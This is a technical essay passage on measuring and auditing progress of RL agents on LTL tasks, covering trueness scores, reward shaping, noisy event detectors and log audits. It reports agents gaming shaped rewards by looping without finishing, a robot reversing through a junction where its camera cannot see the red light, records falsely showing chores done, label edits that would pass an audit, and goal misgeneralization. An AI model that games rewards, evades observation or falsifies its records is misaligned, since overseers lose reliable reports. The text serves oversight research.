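*Semantic Labelling and Learning for Parity Game Solving in LTL Synthesis* (Křetínský, Manta and Meggendorfer, 2019) introduced trueness, a score that requires no automaton. Trueness is the share of truth assignments that satisfy the formula after each outermost temporal part is replaced with an independent variable. The parcel formula becomes x ∧ y ∧ z, which is true under one of eight assignments, so its trueness is 1/8. Each completed conjunct removes a variable and doubles the score.

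| Remaining formula | Steps left, single events | Steps left, any label | Weighted distance | Trueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ (¬d U l) | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| ¬h U d | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| false | no path | no path | 6 | 0 |

Křetínský and colleagues developed trueness for games in which a system and its environment take turns choosing which propositions are true. In random games with safety or co-safety formulas, choosing moves with the best trueness immediately gave a winning strategy in 65% of cases, against 32% for random moves. Trueness suits these games because a player can make a proposition true just by choosing it, whereas a robot has to drive to the shelf to make "at the shelf" true. Among learned agents, SemLTL uses changes in trueness as part of its input.

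Trueness depends on how a program writes the formula. The task "go to red, then green" is written F(red ∧ F green), which has one outermost temporal part and scores 1/2. When the agent reaches red, the remaining formula simplifies to F green, which also scores 1/2, so the score stays the same even though the agent has completed the first sub-goal. If the program skips the simplification, the remaining formula is F green ∨ F(red ∧ F green), which scores 3/4.

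Treating the parts as independent can also hide a contradiction. Abate and colleagues give the example F r ∧ G¬r, "reach r at some point and never reach r". No trace satisfies it, but its trueness is 0.25. Křetínský and colleagues give a similar example, G a ∧ G¬a, and point out that unfolding each G into its present and future parts gives a ∧ G a ∧ ¬a ∧ G¬a, which is plainly false. But unfolding F r ∧ G¬r gives (r ∨ F r) ∧ ¬r ∧ G¬r, which one of eight assignments still satisfies. A robot that stays away from r therefore keeps a positive score forever, even though a search of the automaton would find no path to acceptance.

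### Effort and probability

When only ¬h U d remains, the robot has one step left and a trueness of 1/2, whether it is at the door or six floors below. In the earlier locking-door example, an agent that has entered the wrong room and reached blue still has to satisfy F red. Its trueness is also 1/2, but its chance of success is zero.

Trueness matches the probability of success when each temporal part has an independent 50% chance of coming true, but the two can otherwise differ. The task of visiting three rooms has the same form as the parcel task and starts with a trueness of 1/8. The planner's probability of success would also be 1/8 if each door were open half the time, but with the actual doors it is 0.729.

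### Paying for progress

A designer can use any of these scores to give an agent intermediate rewards. But if the agent receives a bonus whenever the score improves, on some tasks it can collect bonuses repeatedly without ever finishing. One example is F(a ∧ X b), "reach a, and b at the very next step". Its trueness starts at 1/2. After {a}, the remaining formula is b ∨ F(a ∧ X b), with a trueness of 3/4. If the next label is empty, the formula returns to F(a ∧ X b) and the trueness to 1/2, so the agent can repeat these two steps to earn the bonus again.

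An agent that produces {a}, {}, {a}, {} and so on gains 1/4 and loses it again forever. If it receives a bonus for gains and no penalty for losses, then with a discount factor of 0.94 the bonuses are worth

0.25 × (1 + 0.94² + 0.94⁴ + …) ≈ 2.15

The best policy is never to finish the task, because finishing it immediately with {a}, {b} earns only two bonuses of 0.25 and a final reward of 1, worth 0.25 + 0.94 × 1.25 ≈ 1.43.

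The progression measure prevents this by giving no reward for a step that the automaton can undo. But the agent then gets no reward for reaching *a*, so the measure provides no guidance on this task until the agent completes it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of bonus that avoids the problem without ignoring reversible steps. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

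γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the state has to include the remaining formula, and Φ can be that formula's trueness. With γ = 0.94, the agent gains 0.94 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.205 when it reaches a and loses 0.28 on the empty label that follows, so each round trip results in a small net loss.

The same cancellation happens on every route. When we add up the discounted bonuses over a run of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

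γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless run, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run can end, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases, every policy receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. They can still speed up learning because the agent gets feedback before the end. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends shaping to uncertain labels.

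This guarantee is a drawback when the agent can't complete the task. If the office that should receive the parcel is locked, every policy that breaks no rule earns 0 from the original reward. Potential-based shaping preserves that tie, so the agent has no lasting reason to prefer collecting the parcel and signing the log to doing nothing. A designer who wants the agent to do as much as it can has to change which policies the reward favors.

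### Adaptive reward design

Kwon and colleagues designed rewards for this purpose. They use a later version of the weighted distance, which they credit to *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019). This version replaces 1/|δ(q, q′)| with log₂(2ⁿ/|δ(q, q′)|), where n is the number of propositions. In the parcel task, it gives distances of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

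Their simplest reward pays the agent its progression at each step. A "hybrid" reward also charges the agent for every step in which the automaton state stays the same, and the charge is larger when the agent is further from completion. Neither reliably favors completing the task. Kwon and colleagues show this with their task of collecting an orange and a blue flag while avoiding a yellow one. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and γ is 0.9. The table shows the discounted return of three possible policies:

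| Policy | Progression | Hybrid | Adaptive progression | Adaptive hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, then time runs out | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 | −0.52 |
| Orange flag after 16 steps, blue flag 4 steps later | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 | 12.97 |
| Yellow flag after 5 steps, which ends the episode | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.35 |

The progression reward gives a higher score to the robot that picks up the nearer flag and runs out of time than to the robot that breaks the rule. The hybrid reward reverses this order, because the robot that breaks the rule fails quickly and stops accumulating penalties.

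The adaptive versions change the distances during training. After every N episodes, a program checks how often the agent completes the task. If the success rate is below a threshold, the program adds a large number θ to the distance of the best state that the current policy reaches, and to the distance of every state further from completion. In the example, the robot has been getting one flag, so with θ = 100 the distance after one flag rises from 1 to 101. The second flag is now worth 101, while the first is still worth 1. In the hybrid reward, the penalty for waiting is the distance multiplied by a weight, which the adaptive version divides by θ so that the larger distances don't increase the penalty much. Both adaptive rewards then favor completing the task.

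Kwon and colleagues prove that, with a large enough θ, a finite number of updates produces a reward under which some optimal policy makes the best possible progress. But they measure a policy's progress by the best automaton state it can reach, no matter how unlikely it is to get there, so a policy that completes the task once in a thousand runs counts as making full progress. This guarantee is weaker than that of Lacerda and colleagues' planner, which maximizes the probability of completion but needs a model of the environment. Kwon and colleagues' agent learns without one.

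The May 2025 version of the paper reports tests in an office grid, a taxi grid, a box of floating colored balls and a simulated running robot. Each had a deterministic version, a noisy version, and one in which some sub-goals were impossible. Agents generally learned better policies sooner with the adaptive rewards than with reward-machine methods that used potential-based shaping, and the adaptive hybrid reward did best overall. The main exception was the noisy office, where two reward-machine methods did better. Kwon and colleagues suggest that their agent settled for the nearest coffee machine, which made the rest of its route longer. On the running robot, whose five sub-goals are evenly spaced, a plain reward of 1 for any reduction in distance worked about as well.

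The advantage was clearest on the impossible tasks, where the reward-machine methods failed to learn effectively. Kwon and colleagues explain that these methods give the same potential to completing a sub-goal and hitting an obstacle. The scoring also favored the adaptive rewards, since the test gave one point per sub-goal and potential-based shaping isn't meant to make an agent value sub-goals for their own sake. A fairer comparison would also reward the reward-machine agents for completing sub-goals. Kwon and colleagues found that this made performance worse, but they report it only for deterministic versions of the office and taxi tasks, which the agents could complete.

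### What a percentage hides

Suppose the robot in the parcel task has just signed the log. A dashboard could show four different figures for how much of the task is complete, each correct by its own definition. Counting the steps left gives 33% if events occur one at a time, or 0% if they can share a label. Weighted distance gives 50%, and trueness gives 25%.

Even if the dashboard always uses trueness, 25% could mean that the robot still has to collect the parcel or that it still has to sign the log. A score of 50% could stand for F d ("deliver") or ¬h U d ("deliver, and stay out of the hazard until then"). An overseer deciding whether to let the robot take a shortcut through the hazard needs to know which formula the score stands for.

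The score can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. The traffic-light rule G(green → ¬red U yellow) scores 50% until green appears, then 25% until yellow appears, then 50% again. For "go to red, then green, and never touch blue", the score never rises above 50% because the ban on blue never expires.

A gains-only score has the opposite fault. If two robots sign the log, and one then heads for the shelf while the other drives into the hazard, both have a progression of 1/4. The first robot's remaining formula is (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p), and the second's is false.

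## What if the agent misperceives the events in the formula?

Formula progression assumes that every label is correct. On a physical robot, the labels come from cameras, force sensors or trained classifiers, all of which produce errors, and one wrong label can distort the remaining formula for the rest of the run. An agent can allow for these errors by tracking the probability of each automaton state instead of settling on one state. But if it calculates these probabilities in the simplest way, an agent that keeps looking at the same evidence can become almost certain of an event that never happened.

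### False reports and missed events

In the parcel task, (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ (¬d U l), a single false report of p permanently removes the requirement to collect the parcel. If the detector misses the collection instead, ¬d U p wrongly stays in the formula, but a later report of p corrects this if it comes no later than the delivery.

The other events behave differently:

| Event | If the detector reports it falsely | If the detector misses it |
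|---|---|---|
| p or l | the requirement disappears for good | the requirement stays open until the event recurs |
| d, while p or l is still open | the task counts as failed for good | the record never shows the failure |
| d, after p and l | the task counts as complete | the delivery stays open until the event recurs |
| h, before delivery | the task counts as failed for good | the record never shows the violation |

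A missed event is therefore easy to repair only if the task requires that event. If the detector misses the robot's only step into the hazard, the error is as permanent as a false report of the parcel.

The definition of a proposition also affects how easily a detector can recover from a missed detection. If p means "the gripper has just closed on the parcel", the detector can detect it at only one step. If p means "the gripper is holding the parcel", p stays true while the robot carries the parcel, so a detector that misses it at one step can still detect it at a later one.

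Small error rates add up over a run. If the detector falsely reports p with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Bringing this down to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.01% per step. A designer could get a similar improvement by having the program wait for two reports in a row, since two independent errors occur in a row in only one of 10,000 pairs of steps.

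Both calculations assume that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose instead that the detector works perfectly in 99% of runs but has a fault in the other 1% that makes it report p at every step. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but the chance of wrongly deleting the requirement is now 1% however long the run lasts, and waiting for a second report doesn't reduce it.

Rare events cause a further problem, because many of even an accurate detector's reports may then be false. Parac and colleagues give an example on a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor fires on 99% of visits to a coffee machine and 1% of visits to other squares. If the robot is equally likely to be on any square, 10,800 visits include 200 to a coffee machine, which produce 198 correct reports, and 10,600 to other squares, which produce 106 false ones. About 65% of the reports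 (198 of 304) are therefore correct. For an equally accurate sensor that detects the office, which is a single square, the figure is 48%. The true figure also depends on the policy, because a robot heading for the office will be there more often than chance.

### Three ways to infer the automaton state

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose detectors can be wrong. Each task is a reward machine, the automaton with rewards described earlier, and a true labelling function determines which state the machine is in. The agent can't use this function. It has only a detector, which uses what the agent has observed so far to estimate, for example, the probability of each label. The agent receives the true rewards during training, so a simulator or a person has to know the true labels at that stage, but not afterwards.

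When an agent can misperceive events, LTL2Action's guarantee that it needs only the current state and the remaining formula no longer holds, because the agent doesn't know the remaining formula for certain. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to one in which the automaton state is a hidden part of the environment's state, so the best policy may have to use the history again. They also prove that the choice of detector doesn't change what the best policy can achieve, since a detector only reprocesses observations the agent already has. A good detector just makes that policy easier to learn.

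They compare three ways of inferring the automaton state. In the simplest, which they call Naive, the detector outputs one label per step, and the program advances the automaton as if that label were true. Any error carries over into every later state.

Independent Belief Updating keeps a probability for every automaton state. If b_t(u) is the belief that the automaton is in state u after step t, the update is

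b_t(u) = Σ_u′ Σ_σ b_{t−1}(u′) · P_t(σ) · [δ(u′, σ) = u]

Here P_t(σ) is the probability that the detector assigns to the label σ, δ is the automaton's transition function, and the square bracket is 1 if σ leads from u′ to u and 0 otherwise. The program adds up the probabilities of all combinations of previous state and label that lead to u. It multiplies b_{t−1}(u′) by P_t(σ), which assumes that the detector's errors at different steps are independent.

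Temporal Dependency Modelling predicts the automaton state directly from the whole history, for example with a recurrent neural network trained on past histories and their true automaton states. The network can then learn which observations provide new evidence and which repeat old evidence.

### Digging twice in the same place

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot. Four cells of a small grid contain gold, and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't tell the two minerals apart, so it relies on an estimate of the chance that each cell contains gold.

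For one of the pyrite cells, this estimate is 0.6. A program that uses only the most likely label will record that the robot has gold as soon as the robot digs there. In the experiment, the robot typically dug in this cell and then went straight to the depot.

For the other pyrite cell, the estimate is 0.3. After one dig there, independent updating gives a belief of 0.3 that the robot has gold. After a second dig, the program calculates the chance that both digs failed as 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the belief rises to 0.51. After k digs in the same cell, it is

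1 − 0.7ᵏ

which is 0.83 after five digs and 0.97 after ten. But every dig in a cell gives the same mineral, so the belief should have stayed at 0.3. The formula would be right for ten different cells whose contents were independent. Robots trained with this method dug repeatedly in the same places before going to the depot, while those whose belief rose only on the first dig in each cell tried several cells.

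Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, had already tested two kinds of error in a similar mining task. The estimated probability of gold was either off by a similar amount in every cell or too high in a single cell that contained none. Trusting the most likely label worked well while the errors were small, but failed as soon as the estimate for one cell was on the wrong side of 50%. Independent updating did poorly overall, again because the robot kept digging in one place. A method that treated repeated digs in a cell as one piece of evidence was much more robust.

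That correction is easy on a grid, where the program can list the cells the robot has already tried. A robot that moves continuously almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the program needs some other way to recognize repeated evidence. This is the reason for learning to predict the automaton state from the history.

Independent updating can fail even with the best possible detector. Li and colleagues prove this with a small abstract example, adapted here to the parcel. The robot closes its gripper in the dark, with a 50% chance of having caught the parcel. One step later, a light comes on and the gripper is empty, so the robot never had the parcel. The belief that p has occurred should now fall to 0. But the remaining formula has no transition from "parcel collected" back to "parcel still to collect", so the belief stays at 0.5 or higher whatever the detector reports.

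With a good enough detector, all three methods can be exactly right when the agent can see the full state of the environment, but only prediction from the whole history can be exactly right when part of the state is hidden.

### The red light and the kitchen

Li and colleagues also tested the methods in three environments that require neural networks. For each, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behavior with correct labels. They then trained agents with PPO, the algorithm that LTL2Action uses, and averaged the results over eight runs. For comparison, one agent received the correct labels throughout, and another had a recurrent network but no information about the automaton.

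The agents behaved as follows:

| Environment | Trusting each label | Independent updating | Prediction from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs in a pyrite cell and leaves | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and finishes the chores | stays outside | enters and finishes the chores |
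| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

In Traffic Light, the robot has to fetch a package and drive home through a junction. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. The light tends to be red less than half the time, which makes "no red light crossed" the most likely label. A program that uses this label never records a violation. Robots trained with it often reversed through the junction, even when the light was red, because this was faster. They received the true penalty only when they got home.

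More data would not have solved this problem. Li and colleagues kept training the detectors on the agent's own experience in both Traffic Light and Kitchen, but a detector can't learn the color of a light that the camera doesn't show. With independent updating, the program at least recorded a substantial chance that the robot had crossed on red, and the robot learned to face the light and wait.

In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer and has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step in the foyer as another 1/3 chance that a given chore is done. After t steps, its belief that the chore was done at some point is

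1 − (2/3)ᵗ

After ten steps, the estimated probability of completion is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three together. The true probability that all three are done is still 1/27, or about 4%. The robot wandered around outside the kitchen without doing the chores, while its record listed them as almost certainly complete.

The Kitchen robot that trusted each label also had an inaccurate record. Each chore is more likely to need doing than not, so the record listed all three as unfinished, even when some were already done. This error was harmless because it sent the robot into the kitchen, where it could see what was left. An overseer therefore can't infer from a successful run that the record was accurate throughout.

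The Colour Matching task supports the same conclusion. A simulated car has to touch the pillar whose color matches the instruction and then enter a portal. All three methods produced effective agents, but only prediction from history tracked the automaton state accurately when the car acted randomly. Li and colleagues suggest that trained agents drove close enough to the pillars that it was clear whether the car counted as touching one.

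Across all the environments, the agents that used prediction from history learned about as fast as those with the true labels and did about as well in the end. The agents without the automaton made little progress.

To test the beliefs directly, Li and colleagues ran each method on 100 episodes of random behavior and measured the average log probability it assigned to the true automaton state. Prediction from history was the most accurate in every environment. The test episodes came from the same random policy as the detectors' training data, so they don't show how accurate the beliefs are once an agent has learned to act on them. The reversing robot, which deliberately spent time where its detector couldn't see, suggests that accuracy could then be very different.

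Prediction from history also has drawbacks. The network needs training data labelled with the true states of one particular automaton, so a new task generally requires new data. Some transitions may be too rare in that data for the network to learn. An agent such as LTL2Action, which has to follow formulas it has never seen, can't easily use such a network. An overseer can't reproduce the network's beliefs by progressing the formula through the logged labels.

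### A vision-language model as detector

A designer could avoid training a new detector for each environment by asking a general-purpose vision-language model about images of the scene. Li and colleagues tried this in Traffic Light with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They gave it a picture of the whole grid, with the robot shown as a red triangle, and asked for the color of the cell containing the triangle. The program used the one-word answer to determine which propositions were true.

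On the same 100 random episodes, GPT-4o was nearly as useful as the detector trained on correct labels, and much better than a network with random weights. This was true whether the program trusted each label or used independent updating.

The test was easy, with simple computer-drawn images and a question about a single color. Li and colleagues also didn't train an agent with these labels, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Newer models can probably identify events in more complicated scenes, but they still can't detect a light outside the picture. A model that misreads one image is also likely to misread the next, nearly identical one, and independent updating handles such repeated errors badly.

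### Learning the detector from examples

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train an agent without giving it true rewards or correct labels while it learns the task. They first train a classifier to predict labels from states, using a fixed set of recorded trajectories with the correct label at every step. A designer can then give the agent any reward machine that uses the same propositions. At each step, a program runs the classifier, uses the predicted labels to advance the machine, and gives the agent the reward the machine specifies.

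The researchers tested this in a grid world with image observations and in a simulated robotics environment. Their agents did better, judged by the true labels, than agents that learned to interpret whole tasks directly from data. Their agents could also learn behaviors that never appeared in the original trajectories.

The method reduces the work of writing detectors by hand, but it also removes a safeguard present in the 2024 experiments, where an agent that acted on a false label could still receive a penalty based on what actually happened. In this method, the classifier's output determines the record, the agent's input and the reward, so nothing in training would correct an error like that of the gripper detector described earlier.

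An overseer would need some independently checked labels to find such an error. Some of these labels should come from the trained agent's own runs, because it may reach situations that the original trajectories did not cover.

### When the agent also has to learn the task

Prob-IRM addresses a harder problem, in which the labels are noisy and the agent also doesn't know the reward machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for small grid worlds. In October 2026, Parac and colleagues published a version that trains neural-network policies and also works in continuous environments.

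The method alternates between learning the machine and training the agent:

1. A program converts each sensor report into a probability, as in the coffee example.
2. For each episode, it generates ten possible traces by randomly deciding whether each proposition was true at each step, according to these probabilities.
3. It marks each trace as a success, a failure or incomplete. The method assumes that the agent learns this outcome with certainty, for example from a human supervisor.
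4. ILASP, a system that finds logical rules to fit examples, searches for a small reward machine that classifies the traces correctly. Misclassifying a trace adds a penalty, which is larger for traces that come up often. ILASP can therefore ignore a few unlikely traces in exchange for a simpler machine.
5. The agent trains with this machine, using independent updating to track its state. If the beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the known outcomes, ILASP looks for a better machine. When it finds one, the agent's training starts again.

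The main experiments used sensor confidence levels of 100%, 90% and 80%. Confidence is the probability that a report is correct, which is different from how often the sensor makes a mistake. On the coffee map, for example, a sensor with 80% confidence gives the right answer on about 99.5% of visits to any kind of square, so the noise is milder than the 80% figure may suggest.

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with an agent that had the same noisy sensors but a correct, handwritten reward machine. The tasks, set in an office grid, were to bring coffee to the office, to bring both coffee and mail, and to visit four locations in order. Only the sensors for the first required event were noisy. Prob-IRM took longer to learn but eventually matched the other agent on the two delivery tasks at every noise level. On the four-location task, it succeeded at 100% and 90% confidence but did worse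 at 80%, because of one particularly difficult set of maps.

An earlier method for learning reward machines, which assumes perfect labels, did well on these tasks without noise but much worse with noise. A recurrent agent without a reward machine never learned to complete them reliably. In a continuous environment where the agent must touch colored balls in a given order, Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at every noise level.

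When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors in the coffee task noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. The handwritten machine describes the task correctly, but small chances of a false "coffee" and a false "office" accumulate at every step, and the program can end the episode early because it wrongly registers the task as finished. The machine Prob-IRM learned slowed this accumulation and was more useful for training. But an overseer has reason to be cautious about it, because a machine that compensates for faulty sensors may no longer describe the task someone wanted done.

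With 80% confidence, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of a successful trace without errors falls exponentially as tasks get longer, which leaves ILASP with too few clean examples.

They also replaced the artificial noise with simple classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random episodes. Prob-IRM then did slightly worse than the handwritten machine, and neither reached the best possible result. The classifiers were least accurate for the decorations, which the robot had to avoid, so the record was least reliable about whether the robot had broken that rule. The average F1 score, which combines missed events and false reports on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for the decorations and 0.94 for the coffee machine.

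Prob-IRM has the weakness of independent updating. Parac and colleagues extend their coffee example by having the robot stay on the same square while the sensor keeps firing, and the belief that the robot has reached a coffee machine rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. If a lasting fault makes the sensor fire on that square, the repeated reports add no information and the belief should stay at 0.65. If the sensor's errors are independent from one step to the next, Bayes' rule gives a probability above 99.9% after three reports, so 0.96 is wrong in both cases. Parac and colleagues found that the error had little practical effect in their experiments, but in the Kitchen experiment the same kind of error kept the robot from doing its job.

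Parac and colleagues describe two other limitations. If the robot can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, every successful trace contains both, so the learned machine may require only the office and the record would omit a required sub-goal. The learning process can also, in theory, alternate forever between two incomplete machines, although they consider this unlikely in practice.

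### What a record should show when labels are uncertain

A record can list several possible remaining formulas with their probabilities. Suppose the robot in the parcel task signs the log, then gets a report of p that is 65% likely to be correct, and then goes to the door, where the detector for d checks only its position. If the other labels are certain, the two kinds of record look like this:

| Reported event | Record that trusts each label | Record with probabilities |
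|---|---|---|
| l | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p): 100% |
| p, 65% likely | ¬h U d | ¬h U d: 65%; (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p): 35% |
| d | true | true: 65%; false: 35% |

The record with probabilities is most useful after the second report, while the robot can still check its gripper. After the delivery, there is a 35% chance that the robot has failed permanently. A designer could have the robot check any uncertain requirement before it takes a step that would make a mistake impossible to correct.

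These probabilities depend on assumptions, so the record should also show where they come from. For each proposition, an overseer needs to know how often the detector reports it falsely or misses it, preferably from tests on the kind of behavior the trained agent shows. The record should group reports that rely on the same evidence, such as ten digs in one cell or three readings from one square.

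If the relationship between the errors is unknown, the program can show a range. For two digs that each have a 0.3 chance of having found gold, the chance that at least one did is between 0.3 and 0.6. It is 0.3 if the digs always give the same result, and 0.6 if at most one of them can succeed.

The record also needs a way to mark an event as unobserved. When the robot reverses through the junction, its camera never sees the light, but an empty label suggests that it did not cross on red. An entry such as "red light: not visible" lets an overseer see that the robot may have broken the rule, and notice if it keeps choosing routes where nobody can tell whether it did.

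The program should keep the original observations so it can correct a label when better evidence arrives. If the robot checks its gripper before the delivery and finds that it never picked up the parcel, the program can remove the false p from the log and progress the formula again from that step. This restores ¬d U p to the remaining formula, and the robot can go back to the shelf.

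## What does a correct record prove about the agent?

If the labels are true, recomputing the remaining formulas confirms which requirements are still open. It doesn't show whether the agent can still meet them, what else the agent has done, or what the agent is pursuing.

### Auditing a log

An audit starts from the original formula, which should come from the person who set the task. If the auditor takes it from the log and someone has altered it there, every later row may be consistent with the wrong task. The auditor then progresses the formula through the logged labels and compares each result with the logged remaining formula. A separately written program is best for this, because the original software would repeat its bugs.

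Two programs may write the same requirement differently, for example as F green and as F green ∨ F(red ∧ F green), so the auditor has to check whether the formulas are equivalent. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ) is unsatisfiable. Satisfiability tests can be slow, but an auditor working after the run has time for them.

Suppose that a robot with the parcel task leaves this log:

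| Step | Label | Logged remaining formula | Auditor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U p) ∧ (¬d U l) | the same |
| 2 | {p} | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U l) | the same |
| 3 | {} | ¬h U d | (¬h U d) ∧ (¬d U l) |
| 4 | {d} | true | false |

At step 3, the requirement to sign the log disappears although the label contains no l. The auditor keeps ¬d U l, which the delivery at step 4 makes false. The log records a success, but its labels show that the robot failed.

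The last two rows disagree with the auditor's results because of a single error. The auditor can check this by progressing each logged formula by one label and comparing the result with the next logged formula. Only step 3 fails this check, because step 4 follows correctly from the wrong formula logged at step 3.

The audit can't show which part of row 3 is wrong. The progression program may have dropped a requirement, or the robot may have signed the log and the logging program may have failed to record the l. In the second case, the formula is right, the label is wrong and the robot succeeded. The auditor needs the original observations to tell which happened.

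The error may also explain the robot's behavior. If the robot received ¬h U d as input after step 3, as an LTL2Action agent would, it responded correctly by going straight to the door, and the fault lies in the progression program. An auditor who recomputed the formulas without comparing them with the logged ones would wrongly blame the policy.

When every row matches, the last remaining formula is exactly what the original task still requires, given these labels. But someone who wanted to hide the missing signature could change the label at step 3 to {l}, and the log would pass.

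The labels therefore have to come from a source the agent doesn't control, such as a detector whose output it can't edit. The logbook's own software, for example, could report the signature. The source should also number the steps and include the empty labels. The labels {a}, {}, {b} don't complete the task F(a ∧ X b), "reach a, and b at the very next step", but if the empty label is missing, the task appears complete.

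An agent can also influence labels without editing them. The robot in the last section didn't alter its detector, but it chose to reverse through the junction, so its camera couldn't see the traffic light.

### Sub-goals that are open but out of reach

A remaining formula is logically open if some sequence of labels would satisfy it. It is reachable if the agent could still produce such a sequence from its current position in the environment. The record is enough to test whether the formula is logically open, but not whether it is reachable, which depends on the environment's state and on what the agent's actions can do. In the locking-doors experiment described earlier, F red was still logically open but no longer reachable after the agent had locked itself in the wrong room.

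Such mistakes are common in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays it on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. If the corner isn't a target, the player can no longer solve the level. Let bᵢ mean "target i has a box on it". The task is F(b₁ ∧ b₂ ∧ b₃ ∧ b₄), and the remaining formula is the same before and after a push that makes the level unsolvable.

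Sometimes an agent destroys what it needs to complete its task by working too fast. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a grid world in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left. The agent learned to chop trees before it learned to leave some standing, and it usually cleared the whole grid. It eventually learned to chop sustainably if new trees could still appear at a very low rate, but in a version where they could not, the trees never grew back.

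For the task GF c, "chop a tree infinitely often", the remaining formula stays GF c in both versions. A count of completed rounds would show that chopping had stopped, but not whether it could ever resume.

A designer can make some dead ends visible by defining propositions for them. If k means "a box is stuck in a corner without a target", the Sokoban task becomes ¬k U (b₁ ∧ b₂ ∧ b₃ ∧ b₄), and pushing a box into such a corner makes the formula false. But this only works for traps the designer has thought of. Two boxes side by side against a wall can also block each other permanently, and k doesn't cover that case.

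A program with a complete model of the environment could search for any remaining way to succeed, but this search can be difficult. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so a general test for whether a position is still solvable may be impractical on large boards.

### Effects outside the vocabulary

Suppose the parcel robot knocks over a lamp on its way to the door. None of the propositions p, l, d and h is about lamps, so the label for that step is {}, as it would be if the lamp were still standing. The audit will pass because the logged formulas follow from the labels.

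A stricter formula over the same propositions would not help, because no formula can distinguish two runs with the same labels. The designer has to add a proposition b, "the robot has broken something", and a detector for it. The requirement ¬b U d then prohibits breakage before delivery and keeps the task co-safe. The overseer still relies on someone having listed the kinds of damage that matter.

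Training also gives the robot no reason to avoid damage that the formula leaves out. Suppose the robot can deliver in eight steps by driving through the lamp or in ten by going around it. With a discount factor of 0.94, a successful delivery is worth 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.61 by the direct route and 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54 by the detour. A robot that maximizes its return will therefore break the lamp every time, and its record will show no failures.

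The tree-chopping task has the same problem. A detector for "tree chopped" reports each success but not how many trees are left, so the record doesn't show when the trees are about to run out.

### The right record with the wrong goal

The progression program works only from the labels, so it would produce the same record for any policy that led to the same labels, even one that chose its actions at random. A completed sub-goal shows that the agent's behavior met a requirement, but it may have done so for reasons that won't hold elsewhere.

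Some LTL agents never receive the formula. For example, GCRL-LTL trains its policy without LTL formulas, according to *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for such agents. During a full task, the remaining formula describes the goal of the program around the policy, while the policy receives one destination at a time.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can succeed for the wrong reason. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

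This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The reward was correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behavior. If a program had tracked the task F c ("collect the coin") during training, every successful level would have ended with the formula true. Those records would have been correct, but they would have provided no evidence of what the agent would do when the coin moved.

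Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. An overseer who wants to learn from past records should therefore ask which situations they cover, because adding more runs doesn't help show which of two goals the agent has if both goals would produce the same behavior in those runs.

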